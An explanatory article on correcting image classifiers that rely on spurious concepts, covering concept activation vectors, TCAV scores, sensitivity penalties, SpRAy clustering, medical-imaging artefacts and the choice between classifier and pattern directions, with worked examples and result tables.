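# Debiasing trained models by reducing their sensitivity to spurious concepts

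## Spurious concepts and conceptual sensitivity

Debiasing by reducing concept sensitivity is a family of machine learning methods for correcting trained models that rely on spurious concepts. A *spurious concept* is a feature that people can recognise and name, and that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a cow classifier that responds mainly to the grass around the cow. Researchers represent such a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and measure how much the output changes when the activations move along that direction. They then train or edit the network to reduce this sensitivity.

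The failure is common, and some of the most worrying cases are in medicine. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and other networks that seemed to detect cancer but relied on the staining patterns of a particular laboratory. Different research communities use different names for the problem, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

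### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs to train and test a classifier that separates cows from camels: 490 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 490 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. A model that ignores the animal and labels every grass photograph "cow" and every sand photograph "camel" gets 980 of them right. If the developer holds out a random fifth of the photographs for testing, the mix is roughly the same, so the model scores about 98% there too. A good cow detector that fails on a few blurred pictures could get the same score. To tell the two models apart, the developer needs photographs such as a cow on a beach, which the first model would label "camel".

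The network readily learns to rely on the grass because both cues fit the labels and grass is easier to compute. Delzer and Bender describe this as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on easy-to-fit cues, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, when several cues predict the label. The twenty exceptions do little to prevent this, since a large network can memorise them.

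A better test scores the exceptions separately. Each photograph has a class label (cow or camel) and a *confounder label*, a yes/no mark for whether the spurious concept is present. Photographs that share both labels form a *group*, so two classes and one spurious concept make four groups. *Average group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, and *worst group accuracy* is the lowest of them. The grass detector gets 100% on cows on grass and on camels on sand, and 0% on the other two groups. Its average group accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing, and its worst group accuracy is 0%.

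Labelling confounders involves some choice. An added watermark is either present or absent, but gender and background colour have no natural "yes", and Delzer and Bender assign that label arbitrarily. They also split continuous features at a threshold. They built the mix in the cow example into four of their datasets, each with 800 images for training and 200 for validation (the data used to tune a method). Each of the small groups therefore has two validation images, and its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so even the right measure can be a poor guide when the exceptions are this rare.

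The best-known demonstration with real photographs comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained to minimise average error was 97.3% accurate on test images with the usual mix, but only 60.0% accurate on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits and the spurious concept was gender, the corresponding accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images even in the worst group, so they had fitted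 the rare cases without learning enough from them to handle new ones.

Waterbirds remains in use: *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) still treats waterbirds on land as the worst group to improve, now with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Anyone comparing results across such papers has to watch the word "average". In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), average accuracy weights each group by its size in the training data, which makes it close to ordinary test accuracy. Delzer and Bender weight the groups equally. The gap between the two conventions is large, as figures for ordinarily trained models in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) make clear:

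| Dataset | Groups weighted as in training | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.08% | 88.09% | 70.65% |
| CelebA | 95.33% | 81.18% | 44.89% |

A developer can learn from group accuracies that a model fails on images of cows without grass, but has to look inside the network to find out how to repair it.

### From a network to a concept direction

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. We can split the network into two parts after any chosen layer. The *feature extractor* turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers a(x), the *activations* of that layer. The *head*, h, turns those activations into the output. In a classifier, the output is usually one raw score per class, which a final step converts into probabilities.

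Where to cut the network is a matter of judgement, because the best choice varies with the concept and the type of network. Researchers tend to cut late, since early layers mostly encode edges and colours and deeper ones encode more abstract features. Some concepts, however, are easier to find in shallower layers.

If the chosen layer has m activations, each photograph becomes a point in an m-dimensional space. Photographs with a lot of grass may lie mostly to one side of photographs without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a method for naming directions in the space. An analyst gathers a set of examples that contain the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the feature extractor. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets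 of activations with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept, is the *concept activation vector* or CAV. Scaled to length 1, it is used as the direction for "striped".

The analyst does not have to retrain the network, the concept need not be one of the network's output classes, and the examples need not come from its training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used about 30 pictures from an image search. To check whether a CAV had captured the intended concept, they sorted other pictures by how closely their activations matched the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

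For debiasing, the confounder labels can define the two sets. Delzer and Bender take both sets from a single class. In the cow example, most photographs with grass show cows, so a classifier trained to separate all the grass pictures from all the sand pictures could rely partly on the animal, and the resulting direction would mix "grass" with "cow". Comparing cows on grass with cows on sand avoids this, provided there are enough cows on sand to be representative. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes another way to obtain a CAV, which averages the activations of the positive examples instead of using a linear classifier. A later section discusses which calculation gives the best direction.

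### Conceptual sensitivity

A CAV locates a concept in the activations. It does not establish that the head makes any use of it, because a network can encode grass quite clearly and ignore it when scoring cows. *Conceptual sensitivity* measures the use. Kim and colleagues define it, for an input with activations a and a CAV v, as the rate at which the output changes when the activations move a tiny distance ε in the direction of the concept:

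S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output, the score of one chosen class, changes with each activation. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If S is positive, slightly more of the concept raises the class score, and if S is negative, it lowers the score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁, which grows with how cow-shaped the animal is, and a₂, which grows with the amount of grass. The head computes the cow score as 2a₁ + 3a₂, so the score's gradient is (2, 3). The direction for grass is (0, 1). The sensitivity to grass is 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, so one more unit of grass adds three points to the cow score, whatever the animal looks like.

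This head is linear, so S is the same for every photograph. Most real heads are nonlinear, so S varies between photographs and describes the head's behaviour only for activations close to those of the given photograph. Suppose the cow score included a term that is zero until a₂ passes 1 and then rises. For a photograph with a₂ = 0, that term has zero sensitivity to grass, although a field full of grass would raise the score considerably. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes a measure for such cases, which moves the activations a finite step along the CAV and recomputes the output. In the example, a step of 2 would move the activations past the threshold and reveal the dependence. Debiasing methods have mostly kept the gradient, which is convenient for training because a penalty on it can be added directly to the loss function.

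### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues condense the sensitivities of individual photographs into a single number, because there are too many to read one by one. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), computes the share of a class's inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. This share is the *TCAV score*. If four photographs have sensitivities 3, −1, 2 and 0.5, three of the four are positive and the score is 0.75.

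The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, as Kim and colleagues point out, though they add that one could use a measure that includes their sizes. The sign is often enough for an audit, but it can mislead when judging a repair. If a correction shrinks all four sensitivities to a tenth, to 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the score is still 0.75 even though the model responds far less to grass.

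A score near 1 means that the concept almost always raises the output, and a score near 0 normally means that it almost always lowers it, which is just as much a form of reliance. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as the ideal, since a concept without systematic influence should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. They report the sizes of the sensitivities separately. A head whose sensitivity is exactly zero for every photograph also scores 0, because it has no positive values to count, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from a head that treats grass as evidence against a cow.

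A CAV may also be meaningless, since any set of pictures yields one, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ from 0.5 with statistical significance.

### Penalising the sensitivity

Kim and colleagues used sensitivity to inspect networks. The idea of training a network to reduce this kind of sensitivity came from work on individual pixels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked people to mark the parts of each input that ought not to matter. They then added a "right reasons" term to the usual "right answers" term in the training loss. The new term grows when the output is sensitive to the marked parts. One of their tests used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner.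 The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. Ross and colleagues report that penalising sensitivity to the square overcame the problem.

They considered rewarding high sensitivity to the relevant parts instead, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how high that sensitivity should be. They also chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked parts, since human markings can be imprecise.

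Pixel markings work for a square in a corner. They fail for a colour cast, which covers the whole image, because marking every pixel as irrelevant would rule out the digit along with the cast. They are also laborious, as Dreyer and colleagues note. A CAV gets round both difficulties. It requires only a yes/no label per image, or a separate set of example pictures, and it can stand for a concept that has no particular place in the image. The general training objective is then

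total loss = task loss + λ × sensitivity penalty

where the task loss measures errors on the labels as usual, the penalty grows with the conceptual sensitivity, and λ (lambda) is a number of at least zero that the developer chooses. A common penalty is the square of S, averaged over the training samples. Squaring makes positive and negative sensitivities count alike, so the network gains nothing by turning a bias for grass into a bias against it.

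For the head 2a₁ + 3a₂, the sensitivity to grass is 3 and the squared penalty is 9. If training changes the weights from (2, 3) to (2, 0), the penalty falls to zero and the response to the animal's shape does not change.

How far training reduces the weight on grass depends on λ. Suppose a grass weight of 3 fits the training photographs best, so that the task loss for a weight w is (w − 3)², and the penalty is w². The total loss, (w − 3)² + λw², is smallest at w = 3 / (1 + λ). With λ = 0 the weight stays at 3. With λ = 1 it falls to 1.5, and with λ = 9 to 0.3, at which point the task loss has risen from 0 to 7.29. Some of that rise is intended, because grass did help prediction on the biased training data. Delzer and Bender describe λ as controlling the trade-off between prediction accuracy and suppression of the confounder. As a rule of thumb, Ross and colleagues set theirs so that the two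 terms had similar orders of magnitude, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments.

A large λ does harm when the estimated direction includes features other than the spurious concept. Suppose the estimated direction for grass is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), so it includes some animal shape. The weights (2, 0), which ignore grass, now have a sensitivity of 1.2 and incur a penalty. The weights (2, −1.5) have a sensitivity of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 and incur no penalty, even though they treat grass as evidence against a cow. A large λ would therefore push the model away from the correct solution.

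Even when a CAV is estimated accurately, weakening the spurious concept can weaken a useful one, because the directions of the two concepts may overlap in the network. This overlap is called *entanglement*. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on images with the spurious concept rose with λ up to a point, then fell. They expect strong penalties to hurt when the CAV is misaligned or entangled with something useful.

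The same idea has several names. Dreyer and colleagues build on the wording of Ross and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender call the resulting term a right-reason loss. Gupta and colleagues call it a concept loss. In *Regularizing Model Gradients with Concepts to Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Yang, Liu and colleagues call their version concept regularisation and define the concept with pictures from web searches or image generators. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) groups the concept loss with methods that shift the activations, since both represent the concept by a CAV.

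The formulas differ more than their names do. Gupta and colleagues take the gradient of the loss rather than of the output, and they use the absolute cosine of the angle between that gradient and the CAV instead of the squared dot product. For the cow head, the cosine is 3 / √13, or about 0.83. If training shrank both weights to a tenth of their size, to (0.2, 0.3), grass would still outweigh shape by three to two. The squared penalty would drop from 9 to 0.09, but the cosine would stay at 0.83.

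## Finding a spurious concept in a trained model

A developer can penalise sensitivity to a spurious concept only after someone has identified the concept and collected examples of it. An analyst who already suspects a concept can test whether the network responds to it. Otherwise, the analyst has to search the network's behaviour for unknown concepts, which is harder.

### Testing a suspected concept

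Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score to test suspicions about which concepts a model is sensitive to. In some early tests, they applied it to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which they suspected were sensitive to race and sex although nobody had trained them to recognise either. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that a concept for one racial group was relevant to the class "ping-pong ball". Presumably the training photographs of these objects showed some groups of people more often than others.

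A significant score applies to only one direction in one layer, and it does not prove that the CAV represents the concept the analyst intended. Pictures of women may differ from the comparison pictures in hair length or clothing as well as in sex, and the network may be responding to the hair or clothing. The effect may also be tiny, because the score counts only the signs of the network's sensitivities, not their size.

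High sensitivity to a correctly identified concept is not necessarily a fault. A network should respond to stripes when it scores zebras but not to women when it scores aprons, and telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the task. An insignificant score does not prove that the network is insensitive to the concept, because the analyst may have chosen unsuitable example pictures or a layer that represents the concept poorly.

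The main limitation is that the analyst has to think of the concept first. Delzer and Bender cite a 2019 report by Lapuschkin and colleagues of a model that labelled images "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner. Few people checking a horse classifier would collect pictures of copyright tags.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues exposed such cases with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a model's decisions by how the model reached them. SpRAy compares the explanations for a whole class at once. Looking at explanations one at a time is unreliable because many horse photographs have no tag, and the explanations for those photographs look sensible.

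The analyst first computes a heatmap for every image, which assigns each pixel a share of the output score. The usual technique is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. No relevance is lost, so the pixel values add up to the output score. For a horse photograph with a tag in the corner, much of that total may lie in that corner.

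Next, the analyst builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point and similar heatmaps are linked. Delzer and Bender give one common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1 and very different ones have a similarity near 0. σ controls how fast the similarity falls as the heatmaps differ more. The analyst usually keeps only the similarities between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero.

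The third step replaces each heatmap, which has thousands of pixels, with a few coordinates. The analyst computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues each supply one coordinate per heatmap.

To see why this works, suppose the horse heatmaps fall into two groups, one bright on the tag and one bright on the animal, with no links between the groups. L then has two eigenvalues of zero, and we can choose their eigenvectors so that every tag heatmap has coordinates (1, 0) and every animal heatmap has (0, 1). If there are a few weak links between the groups, the coordinates within each group vary slightly, but the two groups remain separate.

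Finally, the analyst runs a standard clustering algorithm on the coordinates, or plots them in two dimensions, and looks at the images in each cluster. In a demonstration by Delzer and Bender, half of the handwritten zeros in a training set were red and all other digits were white. The zeros formed two clusters, one of images the model recognised by colour and one of images it recognised by shape. A person still has to judge the clusters, because a small, unusual cluster may reflect a valid strategy that the model rarely uses.

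SpRAy could also reduce the work of labelling images for a confounder. Once the analyst has recognised the tag cluster, they can label every image in it "tag" at once.

Pixel heatmaps are similar only if the spurious concept appears in roughly the same place in each image, as a copyright tag does but a ruler beside a mole does not. Researchers can instead cluster the relevances of a deeper layer, where a single neuron may respond to a ruler anywhere in the image.

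### Artefacts in medical data

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) followed the whole process from discovery to correction on four medical datasets. They extended a framework from *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), in which developers reveal a bias, represent it as a direction or an image mask, revise the model and evaluate it again, repeating the cycle if necessary. The earlier paper focused on revision, while the 2025 paper focused more on finding the bias and labelling the affected samples.

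Pahde and colleagues looked at artefacts that were already in the data and inserted one more into a single class of each dataset, so that they knew exactly which samples contained it:

| Dataset | Task | Artefacts already present | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
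| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mostly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged-heart images |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Constant signal in the first second of one channel, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

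They first applied SpRAy to a ResNet50, a common image network, that they had trained on the skin images. Clustering the pixel heatmaps for melanoma grouped together images with the black circle, which is always in the same place. Images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. When the researchers instead clustered relevances from a deeper layer, the ruler images formed their own cluster.

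They also clustered neurons instead of images, treating two neurons as similar if they mattered for the same predictions. This revealed groups of neurons that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. Brightness in the X-rays was obvious when they clustered images but hard to identify when they clustered neurons, because the pictures that most activated the relevant neurons did not look unusual to a person.

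The artificial signal in the heart recordings was present in half of the recordings for its class, so the affected recordings formed a large, normal-looking cluster instead of an outlier. Pahde and colleagues isolated the signal with a method that describes each class by a few typical patterns of reasoning. One of those patterns covered 50% of the test recordings, exactly the share that contained the signal. An analyst who searches only for outliers can therefore miss a shortcut because the model uses it so often.

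Pahde and colleagues report detecting every artefact they considered with at least one of the methods. But they knew which inserted artefacts to look for, so this is not a good estimate of how often an analyst would notice an unknown one.

#### Labelling the affected samples

Pahde and colleagues propose labelling the rest of a dataset by starting with the few affected images that clustering reveals. The developer computes a CAV v from them and gives every other image a bias score, v · a(x), which is high when the image's activations a(x) lie far along the CAV. A person checks the highest-scoring images not yet labelled as having the artefact and corrects any wrong labels. The developer then recomputes the CAV and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

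The researchers tested the ranking using average precision, which reaches 1 when every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it. For rulers, a CAV in the third block of the ResNet50 scored 0.92, against 0.70 for the best single neuron. Scores varied widely between layers. For pacemakers in the VGG16 network, the score was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth.

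Some of the highest-ranked images counted as errors did contain a ruler or pacemaker that the original annotators had failed to label. However, the test used CAVs trained on existing labels, so it shows that a good CAV ranks images well, but not how much work a developer would save by starting from a handful of examples.

For the ranking, Pahde and colleagues used classifier directions, which predict well whether a concept is present. They think the pattern direction, another kind of CAV, is better suited to correction (see the next section for the reasons).

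#### Correcting the models

They then compared several corrections on the inserted artefacts. The pixel penalty is the method of Ross and colleagues, here with exact masks of the artefact. The CAV penalty, which Dreyer and colleagues call RR-ClArC, reduces conceptual sensitivity through further training. Projection, or P-ClArC, removes the component of the activations along the CAV whenever the model makes a prediction, and involves no training. The table gives accuracy when the artefact has been added to test images of every class, including for ViT, a vision transformer:

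| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Pixel penalty | CAV penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, black circle | 28% | 51% | 76% | 59% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 62% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 44% | – | 79% | 76% |
| VGG16, black circle | 25% | 73% | 64% | 58% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 67% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| VGG16, brightness | 53% | – | 82% | 78% |
| ViT, black circle | 27% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
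| ViT, timestamp | 42% | 54% | 42% | 43% |
| ViT, brightness | 25% | – | 31% | 32% |

Brightness has no pixel-penalty results because it has no location to mask. In the two older networks, the CAV penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most three percentage points. Projection could lower clean accuracy much more, as with VGG16 and the black circle, where it fell from 85% to 42%. A variant that projects only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV indicates the artefact is present, kept clean accuracy at 84%.

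The transformer results show that sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a correction. For the black circle, the CAV penalty reduced the measured sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The measurement covers one direction in one layer, and the circle probably still influenced the output in other ways.

The opposite happened with the heart recordings. When the researchers added the artificial signal to all test recordings, the uncorrected model wrongly diagnosed a thickened ventricle in 43% of recordings from people without the condition. The CAV penalty reduced this to 9% and projection to 2%. Yet the TCAV score ended up slightly further from its ideal value of 0.5. The difference was 0.06 before correction, 0.09 with the CAV penalty and 0.10 with projection. In both cases, adding the artefact to test data showed more about the effect of the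 correction than measuring sensitivity did.

Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to draw the pixel masks automatically. These masks were rough, and for the black circle they mostly picked out the edge, which was the part the networks responded to. After the researchers converted the heatmaps into sharp-edged masks, VGG16 was 73% accurate on images with the circle, the same as with exact masks. ResNet50 was 43% accurate with the automatic masks and 51% with exact ones.

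### How reliable are cheap labels?

Labelling looked fairly easy in the medical experiments, where the inserted artefacts were distinct and appeared in at least a tenth of the affected class. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with only eight training images in the smallest groups of most datasets. They ran each correction method that requires confounder labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

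The quality of the SpRAy labels depended heavily on the concept. The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness in simple synthetic images, but for watermark opacity on portraits, accuracy in one minority group was only 20%. SpRAy produced no usable labels for gender in the task of recognising blond hair. Automatic clustering mostly failed, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, which removes much of the advantage of an automatic method.

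Gender is difficult, they point out, because a model has to infer it from many simpler features, such as beards, hairstyles, eyebrows and make-up. The model may use different combinations for different images, so the heatmaps do not separate neatly into two strategies. The watermark was in the same corner of every portrait and varied only in opacity, which may have made the two groups hard to tell apart.

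A more basic problem is that SpRAy groups images by what the model used, whereas a confounder label records what is in the image. A model may rely on a faint watermark in one image but not on an equally faint one in another. SpRAy then puts the two images in different clusters, even though they should have the same label.

Labels can be accurate overall and still be wrong for most of a minority group, meaning the images that show a class without its usual spurious concept or with the wrong one. If a developer has 1,000 images and mislabels only eight, all from a minority group of ten, 99.2% of the labels are correct. But a correction method that relies on the labels then has only two correctly labeled images from that group.

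### Searching the model's mistakes

Another way to find a spurious concept is to start with images the model misclassifies. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, built an interactive tool for this. Users still have to spot the pattern themselves, by comparing misclassified images and naming a concept that seems to explain the errors, such as grass behind dogs. They then measure how strongly that concept is associated with each class.

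*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) automated that step with a *gradient probe*. The probe requires a trained classifier and a separate set of images with class labels, but it does not need confounder labels. It does not change the classifier's weights.

The method first breaks the activations into concepts. For each class, Vitry and colleagues take the images that the model assigns to that class, cut them into patches and collect the patches' activations in a table A, with one row per patch. They choose a layer whose activations are never negative and approximate the table as

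A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it describes every patch as a sum of concepts, without subtracting any. People can interpret a concept by looking at the patches that contain the most of it, which might all show open water, for example.

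The probe then takes a misclassified image with activations a and true label y, and computes

a′ = a − d∇L(h(a), y)

where L is the loss, the gradient is taken with respect to the activations, and d is the step size. The step changes the activations in a way that makes the correct answer more likely. Vitry and colleagues set any negative values in a′ to zero and check which concepts are present before and after.

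Suppose a model calls a waterbird on land a landbird, which is a *false negative* for the class "waterbird". The image already contains the bird's own features, so for a biased model the missing evidence is likely to be water, and the step that corrects the prediction adds the water concept. If the model calls a landbird over water a waterbird, which is a *false positive*, the step removes water. Concepts for the bird itself should show less of this pattern. The spurious concept can therefore be identified from the background changes that correct a biased model's mistakes.

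The bias score S of a concept summarises the pattern:

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN is the share of false negatives that contain the concept after the step minus the share before it. E_FP is the share of false positives that contain the concept before the step minus the share after it. Suppose water appears in 20% of false negatives before the step and 90% after, and in 80% of false positives before and 20% after. Then E_FN is 0.7, E_FP is 0.6 and the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as biased if its score exceeds 0.55.

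This reasoning can fail. If the model misses a waterbird because reeds hide most of it, the missing evidence is the bird, and the step may well add a legitimate concept. Averaging over many errors reduces this problem, but the model has to make enough of them. For a very accurate model, Vitry and colleagues suggest collecting deliberately difficult images.

The probe was tested on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured handwritten digits, with ten training runs for each. On Waterbirds, concepts above the threshold were mostly about the background. The patches that best represented them showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Subtracting these concepts from the activations at prediction time raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Subtracting the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed.

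The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Worst group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random suppression gave 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, so we can conclude little from the comparison. None of the concepts matched gender closely, though they captured hair, lips and eye make-up, which each carry some information about gender. Vitry and colleagues think a method based on patches cannot represent gender as a single direction because the cues are spread across the face. Delzer and Bender had a similar problem when they tried to cluster heatmaps.

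Methods that retrain the model using confounder labels do far better. Vitry and colleagues cite two that reach worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 92.9% on Waterbirds, though with a larger network, and 88.9% and 88.3% on CelebA. The probe is more useful for deciding which labels to collect than for replacing them.

With the coloured digits, suppression lowered worst group accuracy from 31.2% to 15.0%, 23.0% or 30.4%, depending on the mix of colours in the images used for the probe. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape were entangled. The probe also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, so it missed that digit's spurious colour, grey.

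The probe also raised false alarms. In models trained on digits whose colour carried no information about the label, it flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts, again depending on the images. Suppressing them reduced worst group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% and 75.5%. Vitry and colleagues note that no concept in these models scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided the false alarms but missed more real biases.

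## Choosing the direction that stands for the concept

After labelling images for a spurious concept, a developer turns the labels into a CAV. The classifier direction is the best at telling images with the concept from images without it, but it can be the wrong direction for removing the concept. A classifier uses every activation that helps it separate the two sets, including activations that are unrelated to the concept but cancel out noise.

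### Why classifier weights mislead

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain signal comes from. If one sensor records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best linear classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. These weights suggest that both sensors pick up the signal equally strongly, although the second does not pick it up at all. In another example, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who relied on such weights could remove the wrong tissue.

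Haufe and colleagues distinguish between forward models, which describe how a signal changes the measurements, and backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. A classifier is a backward model. A sensitivity penalty requires a forward model, because it is meant to make the output respond less to the change in activations that the concept causes.

The same thing can happen inside an image network. Take the two activations from the cow example, a₁ for the animal's shape and a₂ for grass, and look only at photographs of cows. Suppose that a sharp photograph raises both activations and a blurred one lowers both. If t is 1 with grass and 0 without, and n is the sharpness, which is independent of t, then (leaving out constants)

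a = t(0, 1) + n(1, 1)

Adding grass changes the activations by (0, 1), so this is the true direction. The table compares it with (−1, 1) on four photographs:

| Photograph | Activations | Score along (−1, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, sharp (n = 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Grass, blurred (n = −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| No grass, sharp (n = 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| No grass, blurred (n = −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

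Along (−1, 1), both photographs with grass score 1 and the others score 0, because subtracting a₁ from a₂ cancels the sharpness. Along the true direction, the blurred photograph with grass scores lower than the sharp one without it. A linear classifier therefore learns (−1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the true direction (a cosine of 0.71).

A head with weights (2, 3) adds 3 points to the cow score for each unit of grass. The classifier direction, scaled to length 1, is (−0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity along it is only 0.71. The smallest change to the weights that makes this sensitivity zero gives (2.5, 2.5), but each unit of grass still adds 2.5 points, so five sixths of the bias remains. The sensitivity can also have the wrong sign. For a head with weights (4, 3), it is −0.71, as if grass lowered the cow score.

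### The pattern direction

The pattern direction answers the forward question directly. It is the covariance between the activations and the confounder labels, divided by the variance of the labels:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t) = Σᵢ (a(xᵢ) − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / (N σₜ²)

Here N is the number of images, ā and t̄ are the mean activations and the mean label, and σₜ² is the variance of the labels. Each entry of v is the slope of a regression that predicts one activation from the label. With labels of 1 and 0, the formula reduces to the mean activations of images with the concept minus the mean activations of images without it. In the table, these means are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the pattern direction is (0, 1). Sharpness cancels because both sets contain one sharp and one blurred photograph. Removing the sensitivity along this direction changes the head's weights from (2, 3) to (2, 0), as intended.

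Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert classifier weights into a pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, gives the pattern as the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of the data and divided by the variance of the target. In the cow example, this turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1).

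In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) make the detailed case for using patterns as CAVs. They point out that classifier directions also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation becomes ten times larger, grass changes it by ten times as much, and its entry in the pattern direction grows tenfold. An unregularised logistic regression instead shrinks the activation's weight to a tenth, since a smaller weight on a larger number has the same effect. Developers could normalise the activations first, but they often don't. In the real networks they examined, Pahde and colleagues found that classifier directions had the largest errors in the activations that varied most, a trend that pattern directions did not show.

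### Testing the directions against a known answer

Researchers can check a CAV against the concept's true direction if they can insert the concept, such as a timestamp, into images. To measure that direction, they run each image through the network with and without the concept and take the difference in activations. Dreyer and colleagues defined two measures of alignment using these differences. Sample-wise alignment is the average cosine between the CAV and each image's difference. Overall alignment is the cosine between the CAV and the mean difference across all images.

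The tests used a VGG-16 network on photographs with timestamps, hand X-rays with extra brightness, and skin images with a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. Pattern directions had an overall alignment above 90%, compared with less than 60% for directions from support vector machines (a common type of linear classifier) and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Alignment on individual samples was lower for every method, partly because inserting a concept sometimes changes very little, such as when a black timestamp lands on a dark background.

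When Dreyer and colleagues made heatmaps of the pixels that each CAV responded to, all types of CAV picked out the inserted concepts about equally well. A developer who checks a direction by looking at its heatmap could therefore accept one that is far from the concept's true direction.

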